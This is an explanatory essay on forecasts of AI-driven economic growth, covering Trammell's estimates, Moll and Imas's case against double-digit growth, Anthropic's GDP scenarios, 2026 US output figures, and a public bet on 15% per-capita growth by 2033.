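Trammell calls the robot argument powerful and thinks we will probably automate everything eventually. If robots reproduced like octopuses, growth would be a million to ten million times as fast as it is today. He treats this as a natural central case for a fully automated world, but thinks measured growth could be much faster or much slower, possibly slower than it is now.

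The main reason is that people's spending shifts as they get richer, which the simple formula ignores. They might spend more on goods that machines can multiply quickly, or on new kinds of goods that are harder to produce. Robots that worked 100 times as fast as people could in principle fit a thousand years of invention into ten. But some research has to be done in sequence, and the robots might not invent the same things people would have. As with the string quartet, new goods could make people better off while slowing measured growth.

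Trammell also thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Several of these would hold growth back only because people want to buy them. Banning paid human work and the renting of beaches and artefacts would make GDP grow explosively again, although people would be worse off.

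Trammell thinks it is as likely as not that growth will never exceed ten times its present rate. He sees a one in three chance that a permanent bottleneck keeps growth below that level. In the other two-thirds of cases, where everything is automated, his middle 50% range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which leaves a one in four chance of a peak below ten times. A quarter of two-thirds is one in six, and adding the one in three from bottlenecks gives one in two.

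### Great capabilities and single-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider GDP growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% or 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with predictions from people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. Others have suggested 30% or even 100%.

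Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich we will be before choosing a growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years would be a huge change, but would require growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, we would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

They accept that a standard growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. In their view, though, a real explosion would require five assumptions to hold together:

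1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second assumption matters because chain-weighted growth depends on spending shares. Suppose output of automated goods and services grows by 30% a year and everything else grows by 2%. If automated products account for 20% of spending, the economy grows by 7.6%. Growth of 15% would require a 46% share. Yet automation makes products cheaper, and people may spend the savings on other things, which would reduce that share.

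Moll and Imas expect scarce physical inputs, jobs too messy to automate, and what they call relational goods to remain important. Relational goods are products that people value partly because a human was involved. Imas, who works for both Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, explains them to Patel in *What remains scarce after AGI?*

The list may include more assumptions than necessary, because robots of a fixed design could produce double-digit growth without the fifth. But nobody has such robots yet, and developing, building and deploying them throughout the economy within 10 to 15 years would probably require much faster research. The case against double-digit growth is therefore stronger for that period than for the distant future, which Moll and Imas don't try to predict. Trammell also finds it plausible that slow adoption and regulation will hold growth back for two or three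 decades.

Anthropic's economic scenarios also show that GDP might reveal little about AI's abilities. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports three of these scenarios, in 2025 prices.

| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | US GDP in 2030 | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | has an effect like that of the internet | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | can perform half of all knowledge work | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
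| Extreme | performs nearly all knowledge work and repeatedly improves itself | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

These are results from a model, not predictions. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but companies don't use it for all the work it could do. A gain of 8.3% over four years adds about two percentage points a year to growth. Only the extreme scenario reaches 15% annual growth, and it requires very rapid adoption as well as self-improvement.

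### AI in the output figures for 2026

American growth in 2026 has been healthy but not extraordinary. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports an annual rate of 4.3% for July to September, the fastest in three years. GDP rose about 1.1% in those three months, which would compound to 4.3% over a year. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) gives annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% for the first two quarters. The three rates average 3.0%, compared with about 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024.

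AI is clearly visible in investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the government's first estimates, which show third-quarter spending rising at an annual rate of 37.4% on information-processing equipment and 9.6% on software. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a press report that AI investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the year to September. That figure is third-hand, and it would overstate the effect on GDP if it didn't subtract imported chips and servers.

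These figures measure what companies spend on AI, not what AI produces. A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs is useful. Productivity would be a better guide to usefulness, but Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, writes that the statistics show almost no effect so far. Messer has spent a decade building an AI company, and his article is an opinion piece, so it is weak evidence about productivity.

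Messer compares AI now to computers in 1987, when Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their effect appeared in the statistics about a decade later. Messer cites work on the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls before it rises. It falls at first because companies that adopt a new technology spend time training staff and reorganizing their work, and GDP mostly misses the value of that investment. Messer expects AI to take five to eight years to appear in the data. Low productivity growth is therefore what we would expect if AI were useless, but also if it were very useful and companies were still learning to use it.

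The figures are also uncertain. The government raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, and of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Each revision was larger than the gap between average growth in 2026 and the earlier trend. An effect as small as that gap would be hard to detect within a single year, but growth of 15% would be obvious.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll and four other people bet on whether such growth will occur, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real GDP per person in the United States rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. The fast-growth side will either lose $60,000 or win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on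 Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) agrees with Moll but describes the disagreement as genuine and important.

The bet's rules deal with several of GDP's defects. The latest quarter's figure must be 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier, which excludes recoveries from recessions. American GDP was about 12% higher in the second quarter of 2021 than a year before, but only because it had collapsed during the pandemic. The bet uses a specific BEA series and counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday count AI systems. A new definition of investment would be unlikely to decide the bet, because BEA normally revises earlier years too. GDP can therefore be precise enough to settle a bet even if it is too ill-defined to compare two possible futures.

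The bet depends on the economy's growth rate in its best year, not on its total growth by 2033. The table compares four possible paths from 2027 through 2033.

| Growth in GDP per person | Total growth by the end of 2033 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% every year | 1.4-fold | Moll and Ho |
| 10% every year | 1.9-fold | Moll and Ho |
| 14% every year | 2.5-fold | Moll and Ho |
| 2% for six years, then 16% | 1.3-fold | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen |

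Moll and Ho would win on the path that made Americans richest, but lose on the one that made them least rich. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which total GDP grows by 15%, might not be enough for the fast-growth side to win, because GDP per person would grow by only 14.4% if the population grew by 0.5% a year.

A win for the fast-growth side would refute the claim that such growth is impossible so soon, but it wouldn't show that AI had improved itself, since mass-produced robots of a fixed design might be enough to cause the growth. A win for Moll and Ho would be even harder to interpret. AI progress might have stalled, companies might have adopted powerful systems slowly, governments might have restricted them, or people might have spent their extra income on things that AI couldn't produce. One of Kokotajlo's worst outcomes might also kill everyone before the bet could be settled.

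According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders made an earlier bet on whether either world output or the world's primary energy consumption, which doesn't depend on prices, would rise 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Energy use might reveal growth in the number of robots that GDP didn't capture. But it could stay almost flat while AI software improved quickly on existing computers, or rise sharply because companies built many more data centres to run the same AI systems.
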